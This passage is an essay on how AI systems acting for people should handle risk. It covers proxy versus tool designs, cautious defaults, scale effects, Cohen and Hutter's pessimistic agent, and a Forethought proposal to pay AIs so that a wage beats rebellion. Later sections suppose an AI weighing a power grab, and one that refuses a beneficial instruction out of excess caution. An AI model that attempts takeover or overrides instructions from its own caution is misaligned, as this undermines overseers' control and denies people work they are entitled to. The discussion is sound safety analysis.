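Thoma thinks the choice among these views depends on whether caution is only a strategy or something people value for its own sake, the question that divides Buchak from Stefánsson and Bradley. When people value chances for their own sake, any reason to respect their other values is also a reason to respect their risk attitude. If the attitude is only a strategy, the argument from the patient's interests is much weaker, because a different strategy can serve the same ends. The argument from autonomy then depends on how much the attitude matters to the person. Thoma describes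 someone who always picks the left one of two identical heads of lettuce, and an assistant who picks the one on the right does them no wrong. Caution might matter more than that, as part of someone's character or as a deliberate resolution about how to live.

A cautious person may want someone bolder to act for them, as some people do when they hire a lawyer. An AI should therefore ask the person how cautious to be on their behalf. Their answers to lottery questions and their past choices show how cautious they are when choosing for themselves, which may differ from how cautious they want the AI to be.

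### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models for an AI that takes risks for people. A proxy agent represents its user and tries to take risks as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool tries to get good results for its user, but its developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk. An assistant that sends emails in someone's name is a natural proxy, because the recipients will treat its choices as that person's. An AI that manages a pension could be a tool.

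In their view, the choice between these models depends largely on whether people value how an agent takes risks or only the results. They imagine a careful saver who discovers that an adviser made an extremely risky bet with their retirement money and won, leaving them slightly richer than a safe investment would have. A saver who cares only about money has lost nothing, but one who also cares about how others handle it has a complaint and would be better off with a proxy.

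People who care only about results still need an attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare tools to the investment portfolios that brokers offer. In one broker's hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1 percent a year and lost at most 14 percent, while an aggressive one returned 10 percent and lost up to 44.4 percent. Two savers who care only about money can still disagree about which is better. Similarly, a developer that offers only a conservative tool or only an aggressive one chooses the attitude for its users, though it can let them choose between the two by offering both.

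Many arrangements are possible, from full control by the user to full control by the developer. An AI could copy the user's attitude completely, or copy it unless it is unreasonable. It could start from a default and move partway toward the user's attitude, or assume the attitude typical of people like them. A developer could also offer several AIs, each with a fixed attitude, set an attitude that varies with the stakes and the subject, or give everyone the same one.

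Limits are easiest to justify when the principal isn't the only person at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car that goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its passenger hates being late. Deferring to the passenger would risk the lives of other people, who have their own attitudes to risk and haven't agreed to the passenger's. It is harder to justify limits on an eccentric investment that can hurt only the investor, especially if the investor understands the odds.

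A developer that offers a choice of attitudes also has to help people choose. For a travel assistant, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing how many flights the users of each version miss and how long they wait at the airport. After a bad result, the AI could tell the user that the result had, for example, a 20 percent chance and ask whether they still want it to take risks like that. The answer would be more informative than a rating of the result, because a rating reflects the user's luck as well as their attitude.

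### When nobody knows the person's attitude

Under Buchak's risk principle, when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive without them, but wouldn't need permission to fix them and arrive late, even if it turned out that everyone would rather have left on time.

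The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson has extended the principle to ambiguity. An AI following this version would assume that a new user strongly dislikes both known risks and uncertain probabilities. That would be a big change for the many recent models that usually choose the option with the highest average payoff when they have no information about the person.

Buchak's reason is that people could fault us for being too bold on their behalf but not, within reason, for being too cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that Buchak counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser is too timid misses the chance of a richer retirement and can reasonably complain. Counting losses more heavily than missed gains already assumes a cautious attitude.

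Suppose reasonable risk functions range from r(p) = p to r(p) = p², and an AI can take a 0.7 chance of 100 or a sure sum. An AI that follows Buchak's principle uses r(p) = p², so it values the gamble at 49 and takes a sure 50 instead. A risk-neutral principal values the gamble at 70 and so loses 20 by that choice. An AI that assumes neutrality would turn down a sure 69 for the gamble. A principal with r(p) = p² values the gamble at 49, so the loss is again 20. The two mistakes are equally bad for the people affected, so the case for caution needs some other support.

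Buchak has since suggested that choosing for another person is like dividing goods among their possible future selves. Concern for the worst-off selves favors caution. Thoma objects that this concern would also be a reason for caution when we know the person is bold, even though Buchak says we should defer to the person in that case.

Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, defends taking bigger risks for people who have only bad options. Suppose someone needs 100 units of some good for a minimally decent life. A safe option gives them 60, and a gamble gives them an even chance of 110 or nothing, which averages 55. A cautious chooser and a risk-neutral one would both take the safe option, but it guarantees the person less than they need for a minimally decent life. Hecht thinks the gamble can be permissible if the chooser could justify it to the person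 however it turned out. Other philosophers conclude that vulnerable people need more protection from risk. Thoma cites Jonker, who argues this about development policy.

The principle also leaves open how well an AI has to know someone's attitude before it should defer. An AI will rarely know the attitude for certain or know nothing about it. If a person rates their willingness to take risks as 8 out of 10, assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude would ignore good evidence that they are fairly bold. A better default would be to use the person's answer, and to be more cautious only when a mistake would be hard to reverse or the AI can't ask again.

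### How people choose for others

The way people take risks for others doesn't give AI a clear standard. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. But people took fewer risks for others in medical decisions and more in social ones, such as whether a friend should ask somebody out.

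Financial decisions showed no overall difference either, but the results differed for gains and losses. People are typically cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses, and both tendencies were weaker when they chose for someone else. One explanation is that people feel less emotion about risks they won't bear. If so, they may choose closer to neutrally for others because they are calmer, not because they think the other person wants neutrality.

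How people learn the odds may also affect how cautiously they choose for others. In experiments in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), people who learned about gains from experience chose more cautiously for others than for themselves. The difference disappeared when they also had a description of the odds.

People who choose for others don't seem to try very hard to defer to them. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose on those others' behalf. She observes that if the deferential view is correct, or if a particular attitude is required, people regularly fail in their obligations. The permissive view doesn't imply this. But this supports the permissive view only weakly, because people may well be failing.

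Some of the caution also protects the chooser. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors treat patients more conservatively than they would treat themselves because they fear legal consequences. An AI trained on doctors' decisions could learn this caution and apply it to patients who would not want it.

### One choice or a hundred

A user and a developer with the same attitude to risk may still want an AI to behave differently, because the developer sets a policy for many choices at once. Thoma illustrates this with an AI that sends out a rescue team. The team can go to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks someone facing this choice once could reasonably prefer to save one person for certain.

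Suppose a developer has to decide what the AI should do in 100 such cases with independent outcomes. The safe policy saves 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is only about 0.04 percent (Thoma puts it at under 0.5 percent). Refusing the risky policy now seems unreasonably cautious.

A risk-averse developer can also reach this conclusion. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every life equally gives a 50% chance of saving three people a value of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so in a single case they prefer to save one person for certain. If they apply the same risk function to the total number saved in 100 cases, the risky policy is worth about 141.5 and the safe policy 100, so they prefer the risky one.

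The same reasoning applies to one person who takes many similar risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. A principal with r(p) = p² and linear utility values one flip at −$312.50 and should refuse it. But they value 100 independent flips together at about $7,570, so if an AI makes all 100 decisions for them, they should want it to accept every flip. An AI can therefore look risk-neutral in each choice while following its principal's cautious attitude exactly.

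When the risks fall on different people, a higher total utility may not be enough to justify them. Suppose 1,000 people are like the cautious knee patient, who declines an operation with an 80 percent chance of success. If the AI operated on all of them, their total utility would almost certainly rise, from 700 to about 800. But about 200 of them would have worse knees after an operation they didn't want, and the others' recoveries wouldn't help them. The argument from scale is more persuasive for a rescue service, which is responsible for the total number of people it saves, than for an adviser who is responsible to each client separately.

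Thoma doesn't conclude that the developer's perspective should always take priority. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and letting users set the attitude avoids imposing one attitude on everyone. But that could mean accepting a fleet of cautious self-driving cars that almost certainly kills more people overall. Thoma also thinks it would be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across the whole fleet, or to hold developers responsible for the total harm from choices that make sense only when considered individually.

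### What if the copies fail together?

The argument from scale depends heavily on the rescues being independent. A rescue's success may depend on local conditions, but copies of the same AI use the same model to estimate the chances and can all make the same mistake. The table shows three ways the 100 rescues could be related. In every row, each gamble has a half chance of success, and the safe policy always saves 100.

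| How the gambles are related | Average number saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 | Value of the risky policy with r(p) = p² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 150 | 0.04% | 141.5 |
| A 10% chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, otherwise independent | 150 | 10% | 128 |
| All succeed or all fail | 150 | 50% | 75 |

If the rescues all succeed or fail together, making 100 decisions is like making one very large decision, and the cautious developer should choose the safe policy again. A small chance of a shared flaw makes the result much less certain, but the chance of total failure would have to be more than about 31 percent to reverse this developer's decision. A more cautious developer's decision would be reversed at a lower figure.

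Scale also helps much less when the gamble is only slightly better on average. Thoma notes that a risk-neutral agent would take the gamble even if its chance of success were only 34 percent, for an average of 1.02 people saved. Over 100 independent cases, the risky policy would then save fewer people than the safe one about 46 percent of the time. Getting that figure below 0.5 percent would take more than 33,000 cases.

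Repeating a gamble doesn't average out an error in the estimated odds either. Suppose the chance of success is the same in every case, but the AI can only place it between 30 and 70 percent. A developer who judges by the worst case would value one gamble at 0.9 lives and 100 gambles at 90, and would choose the safe policy both times. So the argument from scale gives a developer a reason to overlook users' caution about independent risks with known odds, but not their aversion to ambiguity that all the cases share.

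Copies of an AI can also change the risks for everyone else. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention flash crashes in markets where automated traders act quickly and alike. A sale that is sensible for one client may be dangerous if the AI gives the same advice to a million others. Developers can see this danger when their users can't, which is a further reason for developers to set limits.

### Making the AI itself cautious

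Developers may also want an AI to be cautious so that it doesn't do something disastrous, regardless of any principal's preferences. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent to be cautious in this way. It starts with many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β, and picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

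For example, suppose four models have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. At β = 0.95 the agent considers the first three, and at β = 0.85 only the first two. If a plan would be disastrous under the 8 percent model, the agent will avoid it at β = 0.95 but might carry it out at β = 0.85. This rule is maxmin expected utility with a set of priors that depends on the agent's beliefs and on β, which the developer chooses.

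The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human, and it does so more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of it asking for help falls to zero. They also show that, for a broad class of events that have never happened before, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely ever to be the first to cause one. These guarantees assume that one of the agent's models is true, and nobody could carry out the agent's calculations in full.

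An agent like this could still serve as an adviser, because it has ordinary probabilities for its models and could report them. Reporting the worst model as its belief would be a mistake, because that would add its own caution to the principal's.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different kind of caution, which concerns only the AI's own resources. Developers would pay AIs for their work and train them to get less and less value from each additional dollar. An AI with goals of its own would then prefer a reliable wage to a risky attempt at taking power. The suggested utility for a wealth of *w* dollars is

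u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

where α sets the degree of risk aversion. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never reaches 1. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a half chance of winning the AI the whole universe, and the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay what they promised. An offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. If it discounts future income by 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

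This AI maximizes expected utility, so all of its caution comes from its utility function. Forethought considered rank-dependent theories such as Buchak's but rejected them for this purpose. One reason is that an AI with such preferences might notice that a series of trades could leave it worse off for certain, as with the bets on Ellsberg's urn, and therefore abandon its caution.

Another reason is the argument from scale. If 100 copies of an AI with r(p) = p² cared about their total winnings, each would refuse the $1,000 or $750 coin flip on its own, but each would want all 100 to accept. An AI with the proposed utility function doesn't have this problem. It refuses a gamble whenever the average of e^(−α × gain) is greater than 1. For independent gambles, these averages multiply, so if it refuses each of 100 gambles, it also refuses the 100 as a package. This matters to a developer worried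 about copies of an AI acting together, because the copies stay cautious however many there are.

The function has other advantages for safety. The AI's willingness to gamble doesn't depend on its wealth, so it won't become bolder as it earns more, and trainers can tell whether a choice was correct without knowing how much it has. Forethought acknowledges that ignoring wealth in this way makes the function a poor model of human preferences. This is another reason not to use the AI's own attitude when it acts for a person.

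### Paying a cautious AI to take a client's risks

Hedge funds face a similar problem with their traders, who are usually cautious with their own money. The funds want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money, and design salaries and bonuses to encourage this. Forethought suggests doing the same for AIs.

Suppose a risk-neutral client can choose between a sure gain of $450 and a coin flip for $1,000. The client prefers the flip. If the AI has α = 0.01 and earns a 10 percent commission, it compares a sure $45 with an even chance of $100. The sure payment has a utility of 0.36 and the flip has an expected utility of 0.32, so the AI takes the sure gain. The client could instead pay the AI $25.49 for a gain of $450 and $69.31 for a gain of $1,000. These payments have utilities of 0.225 and 0.5, in proportion to the client's gains. The flip now has an expected utility of 0.25 for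 the AI, compared with 0.225 for the sure gain, so the AI chooses the flip.

Forethought adds that a suitable payment scheme could make the AI adopt any other attitude toward the client's wealth. A fixed scale of payments for results can do this for any attitude that a utility curve can represent, but not for a risk function like Buchak's. If the payment depends only on the client's final wealth, the AI still averages the utilities of its possible payments, weighted by their probabilities, so no scale can lead it to make the choices that Allais described. A client who wants those choices would have to pay the AI for following their risk function instead of for results, and then check that it was using the probabilities it actually believed.

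It is also uncertain whether training can keep an AI's attitude to risk with its own money separate from the attitude it applies for clients. Forethought hopes that caution learned from small gambles will carry over to enormous ones, and reports early experiments in which it did so substantially, though imperfectly. But the caution could also carry over from the AI's own money to its clients' money. If the AI cared about human welfare in the same risk-averse way, a tiny risk of catastrophe might even lead it to refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good. Developers would need to test both how the AI handles its own pay and how it chooses for clients with different attitudes.
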